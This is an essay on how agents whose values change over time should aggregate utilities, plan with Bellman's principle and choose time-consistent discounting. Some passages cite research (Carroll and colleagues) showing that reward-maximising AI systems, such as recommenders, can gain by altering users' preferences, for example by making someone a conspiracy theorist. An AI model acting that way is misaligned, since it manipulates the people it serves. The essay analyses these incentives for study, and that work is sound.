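Pettigrew argues for averaging on the grounds that a group's joint view should be no further from its members' views than it has to be. Suppose three friends rate the cinema and darts at (3, 6), (8, 9) and (6, 3). A joint rating of (6, 1) would be a poor compromise, because (6, 4) is closer to all three friends' ratings. Pettigrew shows that for any joint rating that is not a weighted average, some other rating is closer to every member's, provided we measure distance as we do between points in space. He defends that measure with further axioms. The argument does not settle the weights. He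 also concedes that the verdict can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes, and asks for a description detailed enough to include everything that any of the selves will ever care about.

Pettigrew uses gambles to measure a single self's utilities. The worst and best outcomes can be given any two numbers, as long as the best gets the higher one, just as a temperature scale can give any two numbers to the freezing and boiling points of water. If the self finds some other outcome exactly as good as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, that outcome's utility is 70 per cent of the way from the lower number to the higher. Pettigrew compares adding up different selves' utilities without a shared scale to averaging the Earth's temperature with one hemisphere measured in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit.

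Aneri's choice requires her different selves' utilities to share both a unit and a zero. The piano lover could do without a common zero when choosing between practice and paints, because she will be the same painter either way and a constant added to the painter's utilities raises both totals equally. But Aneri's choice determines which later self she will have. With equal weights, police work beats conservation by 6.5 to 5. If we subtract 4 from all of her police self's utilities, that self gives police work 6 and conservation −3. Its preferences are unchanged, but police work now averages 4.5, which is less than conservation's 5.

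Pettigrew considers several ways of fixing the scale before giving his own. John Harsanyi suggested that we imagine ourselves in other people's positions, with their tastes, and rank being one person in one situation against being another person in another. Pettigrew doubts that we can do this for the future selves that matter most, such as the parent we might become. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, find such rankings easier to make sense of than others had supposed, but do not think they offer a promising way to compare people's well-being.

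Another rule sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Pettigrew's counterexample is a man who keeps imagining more horrible outcomes. Each one becomes the new 0, which raises the utility of everything short of the best outcome. The utility of a lemon ice cream therefore rises, although he likes it no more than before.

Even if some of Aneri's tastes stay fixed, they can't fully anchor a scale for comparing her utilities over time. Her liking for chocolate ice cream will survive a police career, but a full description of any outcome includes her job, so the value of every outcome changes when her view of the job does. At most, the difference in value between chocolate and vanilla stays the same, and this can set the scale's unit but not its zero.

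Pettigrew's own solution, which he calls matching intervals, compares a change in utility over time with a difference in utility at one time. Suppose that on Aneri's old scale long unemployment was worth −4, police work 3, conservation 5 and running her own nature reserve 9. After becoming a police officer, she judges that police work has gone up by as much as the old gap between unemployment and police work, which was 7, so it is now worth 10. She also judges that conservation has gone down by as much as the old gap between it and the nature reserve, which was 4, so it is now worth 1. These two judgements fix both the unit and the zero of her new utility function. She only has to compare differences, not sense the absolute strength of any desire.

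This is probably the best of the proposals, but it works most naturally for someone looking back. Aneri has to choose before her values change, so she must forecast how much more she will come to value police work. Pettigrew's doubts about whether we can imagine being our future selves apply to that forecast too. She could ask people who have joined the police, but she would then have to compare their scales with hers.

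Even with a common scale, the rule gives Aneri an incentive to change her values. The self that gives police work 10 exists only if she joins the police. If her values stayed the same, police work would score 3 and she would choose conservation. With equal weights, police work scores 6.5, so it has an alteration incentive of 6.5 − 3 = 3.5, which is enough to change her choice. Pettigrew's Aneri gives weight to her later selves' utilities, but she is not a consistently motivated agent.

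### Lives of different lengths

In *Aggregating utility across time*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the practice, common in AI, of giving an agent some utility at each stage of its life and taking the total. By this method, a long, barely tolerable life of eleven stages worth 1 each beats a short, happy life of one stage worth 10, by 11 to 10. Schwarz thinks it is surely not irrational to prefer the short one. Subtracting 2 from every stage, which most theorists regard as a harmless change of scale, also reverses the ranking, since the long life then totals −11 and the short one 8.

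Taking the average instead of the total removes the dependence on where zero is set, but it creates other problems. A long life at −10 throughout ranks above a life of a single stage at −11. And after six stages at 10, adding one miserable stage at −5 gives a higher average (about 7.9) than adding three passable stages at 3 (about 7.7).

Schwarz concludes that utility should be assigned to the whole sequence of stages and should measure how strongly the agent prefers that sequence to others. It need not be calculated from how much she likes each stage when she reaches it. For example, a chess player may care about winning and about surprising her opponent on move 38, and a utility for the whole game can reflect both.

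One part of the objection, the argument from rescaling, applies only if the agent's choice affects how many stages there are or, as with Aneri, which motivation she has in them. Otherwise, shifting the zero adds the same amount to every option. The argument also does not work if the zero has a meaning. If 0 marks a stage that is no better and no worse than not being alive for it, subtracting 2 is not a harmless change of scale, because it turns stages worth living into stages that are not.

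Giving zero utility a meaning does not help with the preference for a short and happy life. Each of the eleven stages is now worth having, and the sum still favours the long life. Discounting can reverse this result. With a factor of 0.9 per stage, the eleven stages total about 6.9, and no number of them would total more than 10. But discounting makes the long life worse because its stages come late, whereas the complaint was that they are barely tolerable. Someone who simply prefers the short life has preferences over lives that do not follow the sum, and Schwarz seems right that rationality does not require them to.

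In Schwarz's alternative, the agent's preferences at the time of the first choice must rank the sequences. This involves only one utility function, so no common scale is needed. The drawback is that if the agent's motivations change, what its later selves like counts only as far as its present self cares about it. An agent that wants to serve its later motivations must still decide how to compare them, so the problem of scale returns within its present preferences.

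### Objectives with different discount factors

An agent may have several aims at once and be more patient about some than others. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI where systems learn from numerical rewards, designers usually assume that rewards are Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the present state and action. Designers also usually assume that one fixed factor discounts all rewards.

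Pitis showed in 2019 that a fixed discount factor can be too restrictive even for a single agent with reasonable preferences. His example is a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths. Walking forever on the low path has a utility of 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. The walker can jump down a level but never climb back, and the routes that include jumps also have given utilities. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and four of these routes imply utilities of −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one, which wrongly ranks the middle path above the low one. No other fixed factor works with just three states. Pitis uses axioms of expected utility and consistent planning to derive a more flexible form, in which the discount factor depends on the state and the action. It can sometimes exceed 1, as long as the future is discounted in the long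 run.

Combining aims leads to a harder problem. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of a person who can work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 to her, and its discount factor is only 0.5 because she cares mostly about playing now. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values gives the following totals.

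| Plan | Total value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if she adds up the values in the same way tomorrow, it will again seem best to play for one day and then work. So she plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

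Pitis proves that, in general, no choice of constant weights avoids this. He assumes that each aim and their combination obey expected utility and consistent planning, and that two courses of action that are equally good for every aim are equally good overall. A theorem of Harsanyi's then implies that the overall value is a weighted sum of the values for each aim, with the same weights everywhere. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂, the discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and the overall factor γ. In today's overall value, tomorrow's value for the first aim has weight w₁γ₁. It also has weight w₁ in tomorrow's overall value, which is discounted by γ, so w₁γ₁ = w₁γ. Likewise, w₂γ₂ = w₂γ. If neither weight is zero, both discount factors must equal γ, so aims with different discount factors have no consistent Markovian combination.

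The fix is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each aim's weight by that aim's own discount factor. After a day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Playing again before starting work is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, and working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so she starts work as planned. The agent needs to track only one extra number for each aim. Pitis regards the choice of the overall discount factor as a normative question and leaves it open.

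The first day's plan was already a separable sum over days, but the example rules out using the same function for every day. From the first day's point of view, play matters less relative to work as time goes on, so the function that evaluates a day must depend on the date or the history. The procrastinator who resets her weights each morning has changed her motivation, much like the saver who always plans to start next month.

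If the agent keeps the adjusted weights forever, its first self's priorities govern its whole future, even if its values later change for other reasons. Pitis suggests historical discounting, which mixes the inherited weights with the agent's current ones at each step, so that the influence of earlier selves fades. He tries it on a version of the example in which the person gradually comes to value occasional play. If the first self has full control, she plays once and then works forever, which that self values at 3.200. If every self follows its own weights, she plays for five days and then every ten days, and the value to the first self falls to 2.635. With nine-tenths of the weight on inherited priorities, she plays once, works for fourteen days, and then plays every ten days. This gives up strict plan agreement, but the first self still values the result at 3.105, about 3 per cent less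 than under full control.

### Fixed discounting with changing tastes

Different selves can also share a discount schedule while their tastes change. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, asks what principle could justify this, mainly for public institutions. Governments set the rates at which they discount future costs and benefits, and successive officials apply those rates even though their priorities differ. The same mathematics applies to one person with many selves.

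In Webb's model, the self at date a has its own utility function uₐ and applies it to the entire future. If outcome cᵢ lasts from date s to date t, it contributes

uₐ(cᵢ) × [D(s − a) − D(t − a)],

where D is a discount function that falls from 1 towards 0 as the delay grows. The total is the sum of these contributions. The selves do not anticipate that their tastes will change, so each follows the present-motivation rule.

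Webb uses what he calls time tradeoffs to observe the weights on time without knowing anyone's utility function. He starts with two streams that the self finds equally good, each of which has the same mediocre outcome during a different interval. He then replaces the mediocre outcome with the same better one in both. If the self now prefers one stream, the interval improved in that stream has the greater weight. At a constant rate of 2 per cent a year, for example, an improvement that lasts for the next ten years has the same weight as one that begins in ten years and lasts about twelve and a half.

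Webb proves that, given some basic conditions, all the selves share one discount function exactly when their time tradeoffs satisfy what he calls time tradeoff invariance. This requires that two intervals with equal weight still have equal weight when the date of decision and both intervals move forward together, even if the later self has different ideas about which outcomes are good. A second condition, time tradeoff consistency, requires the same when only the date of decision moves and the intervals stay fixed on the calendar. Both conditions hold exactly when the selves discount at a constant rate. The United States meets the second condition because it uses a constant 2 per cent, but the United Kingdom does not, because its rate falls from 3.5 per cent to 3 and then 2.5 for longer delays.

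Selves that satisfy both conditions agree about how much each stretch of the future counts, but they can still disagree about what should happen in it. A pianist and the painter she becomes might give next March exactly the same weight and want to spend it differently. (Which weights on the future produce agreement between selves is a separate matter, first treated by Strotz.)

Webb's conditions also don't make the selves' utilities comparable. The discount function in his theorem is unique, but each uₐ is unique only up to its own choice of unit and zero. We could multiply the painter's function by 0.3 and leave the pianist's unchanged without changing any preference in the model. The model doesn't need comparable utilities, because it never adds one self's utilities to another's. An agent that wanted to add them would still need something like Pettigrew's matching intervals.

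## How does Bellman's principle of optimality apply when motivation changes?

Suppose an agent has settled how to compare its motivations and wants the greatest total over its life. It still has to find the plan that gives this total, and its later selves have to carry the plan out. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a method for finding such plans. It rests on the principle of optimality, which seems to guarantee plan agreement as well, provided that every later self uses the criterion behind the plan. That condition may not hold when motivation changes.

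### The principle and its proof

Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, considers processes in which someone makes a series of decisions, each changing the state of a system. The classical approach was to compare every possible sequence of decisions, but with ten options at each of twenty stages, there are 10²⁰ sequences. Bellman remarks that a "practical man" needs only a rule that gives the next decision for the current state, rather than the whole sequence in advance.

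An optimal policy does best by "some preassigned criterion". By the principle of optimality, whatever the starting state and the first decisions, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy with regard to the state" those decisions produce.

Bellman calls the principle intuitive and gives no proof, but the proof is short when utilities are summed. Suppose a plan yields utility A up to some point and B from then on, and another continuation from the state reached at that point would yield B′, which is greater than B. Switching to that continuation gives A + B′, because nothing later can change A. This is more than A + B, so the original plan was not the best. The remainder of a best plan must therefore be the best continuation from the state the plan has reached.

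If outcomes depend on chance, B is an expected value, and a better continuation improves the plan only if the agent has some chance of reaching the state where it begins. A plan that is best from the start can prescribe anything for states it will never reach. Bellman's wording covers the states that any first decisions might produce, so it describes a policy that is best from every state. Plan agreement is a weaker condition because it concerns only the points the chosen plan reaches.

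The proof compares B and B′ by the criterion that made the whole plan best. If the agent adopts another criterion partway through, the proof still shows that the remainder is best by the old criterion, but not whether it is best by the new one. Sniedovich (1986) argues in *A new look at Bellman's principle of optimality* that later writers misconstrued the principle because they overlooked special features of the model in which Bellman stated it. In that 1954 model, the agent maximises a single function of the final state. This function can be a sum of utilities if the state includes a running total, but the model does not allow the criterion to change halfway.

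### Twelve units over three days

The value function Vₜ(s) is the best total obtainable from time t onwards, starting in state s. If action a in state s leads to state s′, the principle gives the Bellman equation:

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [uₜ(s, a) + Vₜ₊₁(s′)].

In words, the best total utility from the current state is the most the agent can get by adding the utility of one action to the best total from the state that action leads to. Backward induction solves the equation by starting at the last period, where nothing follows, and working back to the present.

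Suppose a traveller has twelve units of money to spend over three days. Spending c on a given day yields utility w√c, where w is the strength of her want that day, so each extra unit spent that day adds less than the one before. She expects w to be 1 on the first day, 2 on the second and 1 on the third, and she cannot change these strengths. She measures all three wants on a common scale.

1. On day three she spends whatever is left, so V₃(s) = √s.
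2. On day two she maximises 2√c + √(s − c). At the best c, one more unit would add the same amount on either day, so 1/√c = 1/(2√(s − c)). This gives c = 4s/5, and V₂(s) = 2√(4s/5) + √(s/5) = √(5s).
3. On day one she maximises √c + √(5(s − c)). The same reasoning gives c = s/6, and V₁(s) = √(6s).

With twelve units, she therefore spends 2 on the first day. She spends four-fifths of the remaining 10, or 8, on the second day and the last 2 on the third. The total is √2 + 2√8 + √2 = √72, or about 8.49. Spending 4 every day would give 8.

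On day two, with ten units left, she solves the problem again by maximising 2√c + √(10 − c), and again chooses 8. Her want has doubled since yesterday, but she has no reason to revise the plan, because it already used day two's want to value day two's spending. She can also use the value function to decide what to do if something goes wrong. For example, if she loses five units overnight, she should spend 4 of the remaining 5 and keep 1.

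Bellman's principle saves a lot of work in longer problems. QuantEcon's *Prelude*, a textbook chapter on dynamic programming, describes a household that saves over an unlimited future. Choosing the entire path of spending at once is an infinite-dimensional problem. Once the household knows the value function, it only has to choose one number, today's spending, given its current wealth.

### Motivation as part of the state

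In this example the date determined the traveller's want, so she could plan knowing only the date and how much money she had left. Bellman notes that a momentary utility that depends explicitly on time reduces to the basic case if we introduce another variable. The same device works for a motivation that depends on what the agent does. Let m be its present motivation and s everything else in the state, and suppose that action a leads to s′ and m′. Then

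Vₜ(s, m) = maxₐ [u(s, a, m) + Vₜ₊₁(s′, m′)].

Carroll and colleagues set up their problems this way, with one function that gives the joint probabilities of the next state and the next motivation. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, a 2019 paper that compares designs for safe AI systems, also makes the reward function a variable that can differ at each step.

The equation above follows the own-time rule. Replacing m in the utility term with dₜ gives the fixed-path rule, and replacing it with m₁ gives the present-motivation rule. All three rules define sums and have a Bellman equation, so an agent cannot use dynamic programming to decide between them.

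Suppose the traveller can spend one unit on the first day on a treatment that raises her day-two want from 2 to 3. Her best total is the square root of the product of the money left and the sum of her squared wants. Without the treatment, this is √(12 × 6), or 8.49 as before. With it, she has eleven units left and her wants are 1, 3 and 1, so the best total under the own-time rule is √(11 × 11) = 11. She therefore buys the treatment and spends the remaining units 1, 9 and 1 over the three days.

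This plan satisfies the principle of optimality. On day two she has ten units left and a want of 3, and if she solves the problem again, she still spends 9. But if the treatment took her money and did nothing, the best she could get would be √(11 × 6), about 8.12. The alteration incentive is therefore 11 − 8.12 = 2.88, and without it she would do better not to buy the treatment. So the principle of optimality does not, by itself, rule out altering one's own motivation. If the criterion rewards an agent for coming to want things more strongly, an optimal policy will include doing so, and every later part of that policy will be optimal too.

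Carroll and colleagues prove that the own-time rule leads to such alterations in a whole class of problems when the horizon is long enough. In these problems chance plays no part, there are two possible motivations, and one action switches the person irreversibly from the original to the other. If the best average utility per step after the switch is higher, by some fixed amount, than the best average for someone who never switches, then every optimal policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough. This is because any utility lost in getting to the switch is lost only once, while the gain recurs at every later step. Bob's case is a small example. Turning him into a conspiracy theorist gives less total utility over two steps (0 against 20), but more over three or more.

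### Finding a plan and carrying it out

If an agent solves the Bellman equation and then takes the maximising action in every state, no other policy will give a higher total by the criterion in the equation.

The agent will actually follow that policy only if each later self maximises the same remaining sum, with the same utility function for each date and the same relative weights. If two actions tie, the agent must also be willing to take the planned one. The traveller met this condition because on day two she judged day three by the want she would have on day three, just as she had on day one.

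Suppose instead that on day two she judges both remaining days by the want she has then. She maximises 2√c + 2√(10 − c), and so spends 5 on each day. By the standard she used on day one, her three days are worth √2 + 2√5 + √5, or about 8.12, instead of 8.49. She solved the equation correctly on day one, but she wrongly assumed that her later self would be trying to solve the same one.

Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, distinguish three ways to deal with such a conflict. A pre-committed agent binds itself to the original plan. A naive agent makes a new plan at every step and never expects to abandon it. A sophisticated agent predicts what its later selves will do and chooses its best present action accordingly. A sophisticated traveller knows on day one that her later self will split whatever she leaves into two equal parts.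 Leaving s units is then worth 2√(s/2) + √(s/2) to her, so she spends slightly more on day one.

| Traveller | Spending on the three days | Total by day one's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-committed | 2, 8, 2 | 8.485 |
| Naive | 2, 5, 5 | 8.122 |
| Sophisticated | 2.18, 4.91, 4.91 | 8.124 |

The sophisticated traveller also reasons backwards from the last day, and she carries out her plan. But judged by her motivation on day one, her plan violates the principle of optimality, because the best way to spend the 9.82 units she leaves for the last two days would be about 7.85 and then 1.96. So backward induction does not guarantee plan agreement.

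How much a naive agent must learn to become sophisticated depends on the problem. Hu and Zhou study decisions about when to stop, such as when a gambler should leave a casino. They suppose that the naive agent observes what it actually did, then plans again assuming it will do the same next time. In a problem with T periods, it behaves like a sophisticated agent after at most T − 1 rounds of this. The traveller needs only one round, because after seeing herself split the money equally once, she will allow for it on day one.

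*Consistent Intertemporal Decision Making* (Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues, 1973) proves that naive planning is consistent only if the agent's preferences make the future separable from the present. It adds that when naive planning is inconsistent, the resulting behaviour makes no sense in hindsight from any point of view. The table supports this for day one's standard, by which the naive traveller does worse than the pre-committed one and slightly worse than the sophisticated one, who faces the same unhelpful later self.

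A sophisticated planner needs one function to predict what the later self will do and another to judge the result. Splitting ten units equally is worth 6.71 to the traveller's earlier self and 8.94 to her later self. If she used 8.94 in her Bellman equation on day one, she would be planning by her later self's standard rather than her own. *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, a 2016 paper on problems where Bellman's principle fails, treats the selves as players in a game and derives a system of equations for both their strategy and its value.

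*Here, there and everywhere* (2026) applies this approach to agents whose preferences depend on the state they are in. It proves an extended version of the principle, with added terms for the drift in value caused solely by updating preferences. The gap between 6.71 and 8.94 is such a drift, because the spending is the same and only the standard used to value it has changed. The ordinary principle follows from the extended one when the objective does not depend on the agent's present state in this way.

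We can infer little about whether an agent's motivation is stable from the fact that its stored values satisfy a Bellman equation. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an online essay, treats the equation as a local check on a table of values, in which each entry must match the best entry reachable at the next step. As with policies, some utility function will always fit if utility may attach to every step. A comment on the essay gives one such function, in which the utility of an action is the entry for the present state minus the entry for the state the action leads to.

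The check can rule out behavior only if we restrict what the utility can depend on, for example to the final state. The essay describes an agent that would swap a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, each time with the option of keeping what it has. Utilities for final outcomes can explain these choices only if all three foods are equally good. But the choices are easy to explain if the agent's motivation can depend on what it is holding. Including motivation in the state makes the equation apply more widely, so it is a weaker test.

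### The alteration term in continuous time

If time runs continuously, Bellman obtains the corresponding equation by splitting the total into what the agent gets in a short first interval and the best it can get afterwards, and then letting the interval shrink to nothing. Let the state s change at rate f(s, m, a) and the motivation m at rate g(s, m, a), and let V(t, s, m) be the best total from time t to the end of life at T. Then

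−∂V/∂t = maxₐ [u(s, a, m) + (∂V/∂s) f(s, m, a) + (∂V/∂m) g(s, m, a)],

with V = 0 at time T. This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. The left side is the rate at which the remaining value runs down as time passes. On the right are the utility the agent is getting now, the rate at which it gains value by changing the state, and the rate at which it gains value by changing its motivation.

If the best action is not at the limit of what is possible, and the functions are smooth, a tiny change in the action makes no difference to the expression in brackets. Its derivative with respect to a is therefore zero:

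∂u/∂a + (∂V/∂s)(∂f/∂a) + (∂V/∂m)(∂g/∂a) = 0.

Bellman's condition has only the first two terms because it has one state variable. The term (∂V/∂m)(∂g/∂a) is the alteration incentive, where ∂g/∂a measures how strongly the action changes the agent's motivation and ∂V/∂m measures how much the agent gains, by its own criterion, from that change.

This agrees with the earlier definition, which compared an action's value with the value it would have if it left later motivation on its default path. Over a short time dt, taking action a instead of a default action a₀ changes the agent's motivation by an extra [g(s, m, a) − g(s, m, a₀)]dt. The value of this extra change is its size multiplied by ∂V/∂m. The alteration term is the derivative of that value with respect to a.

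Suppose the traveller can spend her twelve units continuously over three days, with a constant want m = 1. Spending at an even rate is best, so if s is the money left and τ is the time left, V = m√(sτ) = √36 = 6. The derivatives are ∂V/∂m = √(sτ) = 6 and ∂V/∂s = m√τ/(2√s) = 1/4. She now gets one brief chance to spend money on strengthening her want, which rises by k per unit spent. Each unit lowers V by 1/4, because she has less to spend later, and raises it by 6k through the stronger want. Under the own-time rule, she should take the chance whenever k is greater than 1/24, even though the money buys nothing else.

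The alteration term can also be negative. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender system that can offer clickbait, which users enjoy at first but which leaves them disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that plans far enough ahead avoids clickbait because of its effect on users' later evaluations, while one that looks only one step ahead ignores that effect and always offers clickbait. Making an agent shortsighted therefore removes its reasons to leave motivation alone as well as its reasons to change it.

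If the action has no direct effect on how motivation changes, ∂g/∂a is zero and the alteration term vanishes, but indirect effects are still possible. Suppose the traveller cannot change her wants today but could buy the treatment next week. Saving money now would then be attractive partly because it would let her change her wants later, and ∂V/∂s would include this attraction. To exclude indirect effects as well, g must depend only on the date and on m. Her motivation then follows a path that she cannot influence, as in the original twelve-unit problem, and the own-time rule and the fixed-path rule give the same answer.

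The term also vanishes if ∂V/∂m is zero, meaning that the agent could change its motivation but would gain nothing by doing so. The present-motivation rule meets this condition within the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, because only m₁ appears in the utility term and all later actions are assumed to maximize the same criterion. But if later selves will act on other motivations, the agent can still gain by altering those motivations, as the piano lover did with hypnosis.

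### Objectives that are not sums

The proof by replacement used addition only to ensure that improving the remainder of a plan improves the whole plan. Many objectives other than sums have this property.

Suppose that a woman is more patient after a decent day. She multiplies the value of everything from tomorrow on by 0.9 if today yields at least 1 unit of utility, and by 0.5 if it yields less. Consider two ways for her first two days to go, with utilities of 1 and 1 or of 0 and 4, followed by a last day worth z. The totals are

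- 1 + 0.9(1 + 0.9z) = 1.9 + 0.81z,
- 0 + 0.5(4 + 0.9z) = 2 + 0.45z.

If the last day is worth 0, she prefers first two days worth 0 and 4 to first two days worth 1 and 1. If the last day is worth 1, she prefers 1 and 1, because the total is 2.71 rather than 2.45. Her ranking of the first two days depends on the third, so separability fails and no sum of daily utilities can represent her preferences. But the principle of optimality still holds, because a better continuation raises her total whatever happens today.

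Her preferences are an example of recursive utility, in which the value of a life from today on is a function of what happens today and of the value from tomorrow on. Ren and Stachurski (2018), in *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences*, write this as

Uₜ = W(cₜ, R(Uₜ₊₁)),

where c is consumption and R converts an uncertain future value into the certain value that the agent finds equally good. Their central requirement is monotonicity, meaning that a higher value for the future never lowers the value of the whole. Given this, a convexity condition and some technical assumptions, they prove that the Bellman equation has exactly one continuous solution, which is the value function. A policy is optimal if and only if it takes a maximising action in every state, and at least one such policy exists.

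The replacement proof assumed that improving the remainder of a plan raises the value of the whole, which is a stronger condition than "never lowers". Someone might rank lives by their worst day. If today will be worth 1 whatever she does, and she can make tomorrow worth 2 or 3, both lives rank equally. A plan that makes tomorrow worth 2 is then among the best, but its remainder is worse than that of the equally good plan that makes tomorrow worth 3. Ren and Stachurski exclude such plans by calling a policy optimal only if it is best from every state.

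Economists have practical reasons to want this generality. In the standard savings model, as QuantEcon explains, the curvature of the utility function determines both how much a household dislikes risk and how much it dislikes uneven consumption over time. Epstein–Zin preferences, a form of recursive utility common in finance, use separate numbers for these two dislikes. The usual proof of the Bellman results fails for many of these preferences because it requires each application of the equation to bring any two guesses at the value function closer together by a fixed proportion. Ren and Stachurski replace this requirement with their convexity condition.

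Investors often judge a plan by its mean return minus a multiple of its variance, and the principle fails for this criterion. Suppose an investor subtracts half the variance. She will get nothing if a coin lands tails, and can take either 4 or 2 if it lands heads. Planning to take 4 has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, for a score of 0. Planning to take 2 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, for a score of 0.5, so before the toss she plans to take 2. Once the coin has landed heads, no uncertainty remains, and she takes 4. Taking 4 is the better choice after heads, but planning to take it makes the whole plan worse because it widens the gap between the two outcomes.

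QuantEcon recommends applying attitudes to risk one period at a time, to the value of the next state, rather than to the lifetime total. This makes the valuation recursive, but monotonicity still has to hold. The mean–variance formula violates it, since the coin toss still scores 0.5 if she will take 2 but 0 if she will take 4. The chapter also discusses entropic risk preferences, which replace an uncertain value v with −(1/γ) ln E[exp(−γv)], where E is the expected value and γ measures dislike of risk. This is close to the mean–variance formula when the risks are small, but it always rises when one of the outcomes improves. With γ = 1, planning to take 4 scores about 0.68 and planning to take 2 scores about 0.57, so the investor plans to take 4 and does so.

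We can make the mean–variance objective fit the principle by describing the problem differently. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem*, transform the problem into a model whose transitions involve no chance, and show that the Bellman equation holds there. For the coin toss, we could let the state after heads record that tails had been equally likely, and keep scoring both outcomes together. Taking 2 is then still the best continuation. But the investor will take it only if she still wants, after seeing heads, to keep her winnings close to what she would have had after tails.

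## Which weights on the future keep earlier and later selves in agreement?

The traveller with twelve units to spend over three days kept to her plan of 2, 8 and 2 because she gave each day the same weight whenever she decided. Suppose instead that each of her selves counts the present day in full and every later day at half. Her wants are still 1, 2 and 1. On day one she maximises

√c₁ + ½(2√c₂ + √c₃),

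so she spends 5.33 and plans to spend 5.33 on day two and 1.33 on day three. On day two she has 6.67 units left and maximises 2√c₂ + ½√c₃. She spends 6.27 and leaves 0.39.

Nothing has surprised her, and she has the wants she foresaw. On day one, days two and three were both in the future, so halving their weights didn't affect how she divided money between them, and she planned a split of 4 to 1. On day two, only day three is in the future, and halving its weight changes the split to 16 to 1.

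### Weighting the future by its distance

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied this kind of disagreement in continuous time. (The journal volume is dated 1955–56, so some writers give the later year.) His consumer has a fixed stock to use up between time 0 and time T. At time τ he judges a path of consumption C by

Φ(τ) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt.

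Here u is momentary utility and λ is a weight that depends only on how far the date t lies from the present date τ, with λ(0) = 1. The integral includes past consumption, but the consumer can no longer change that, so it does not affect his choices.

The date t also appears inside u, so the consumer can care about the date itself as well as how far away it is. Strotz gives the example of champagne on 26 September. If that date matters to the consumer because it is his birthday, its importance stays the same as it approaches. If he gives it little weight because it is far off, the weight will probably rise. Foreseen changes of taste can therefore go into u, as they do under the fixed-path rule, without making earlier and later selves disagree, since only λ can cause that disagreement.

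We can find the weights that keep the selves in agreement as follows.

1. If a plan is best, moving a little consumption from one date to another gains nothing. So λ(t − τ)u′(t) must be the same at every remaining date, where u′(t) is the extra utility from slightly more consumption at t.
2. Take two future dates, s and t. The best plan made at time 0 sets the ratio u′(s)/u′(t) equal to λ(t)/λ(s). The best plan made at time τ sets it equal to λ(t − τ)/λ(s − τ).
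3. The consumer keeps to his first plan only if these ratios are equal for all such dates.
4. Let s = τ. Since λ(0) = 1, the condition becomes λ(t) = λ(τ)λ(t − τ). The weight for a long delay is the product of the weights for its parts, so the weight for ten years is the weight for one year to the tenth power. A smooth function with this property has the form λ(t) = kᵗ.

This is exponential discounting, in which each year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. Not discounting at all is the special case k = 1. Exponential weights are also sufficient for agreement, because moving the present date only multiplies the integral by a constant. Strotz points out that momentary utility can depend on earlier or later consumption in any way, as long as it does not depend on the date of decision.

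Hyperbolic discounting does not keep earlier and later selves in agreement. In its simplest form, the weight for a delay D is 1/(1 + κD), where a larger κ means less patience. This explains why someone plans to wait for $110 on day 101 but takes $100 on day 100. Suppose κ is 1 per day and utility is proportional to money. On day 0, the extra day's wait lowers the weight by only about 1 per cent, so the person prefers the $110. By day 100, the same wait halves the weight, so the $110 is worth only as much as an immediate $55 and the person takes the $100.

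Strotz supposed that most people are born with weights that favour the near future in this way, and that upbringing teaches them to plan more consistently. He saw evidence of this bias in resolutions that take effect "starting next month" and in the United States Army's practice of giving volunteers a furlough from the day they enlist. Halevy's experiments, however, cast doubt on whether this bias is the main source of inconsistency.

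### Weights that change with age

Strotz's consumer uses the same function λ at every age. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a philosophical paper, stresses that agreement between selves leads to exponential weights only if preferences are also time invariant in this way, so that shifting the decision date and the outcomes by the same amount does not change them. It finds time invariance implausible on its face, since people age and expect to die. Someone who expects to be dead in 2080 has an excellent reason to care less about what she would receive then.

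Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, drop the assumption. Let dₖ(t) be the weight that an agent of age k gives to date t. They prove that the agent's selves agree in every possible environment if and only if, for each age k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

dₖ(t) = αₖd₁(t) for every date t from k onwards.

Each later self's weights must be proportional to the first self's weights on the same dates. Proportional weights are enough because, as in Drouhin's theorem, multiplying all the weights by the same factor does not change choices.

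Suppose the first self gives date 9 half the weight of date 8, while the self at date 5 gives date 9 three-quarters the weight of date 8. The agent can have either 0.6 units of utility at date 8 or 1 unit at date 9. The first self prefers the 0.6 units, because it values 1 unit at date 9 the same as 0.5 units at date 8. The self at date 5 prefers the later unit, which it values the same as 0.75 units at date 8. Whenever two selves have different ratios for some pair of dates, they will disagree about an offer that falls between those ratios, so only weights with the same ratios keep them in agreement.

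Strotz's result follows as a special case. Weights that are proportional and depend only on distance must be exponential. But if the weights can depend on age, the agent can become more patient without ever changing its plans. For example, Lattimore and Hutter consider power discounting, in which the weight on date t is t^(−β), with β > 1. With β = 2, a ten-year-old gives age twenty 25% of the weight she gives the present, since (10/20)² = 0.25. At fifty, she gives age sixty 69%.

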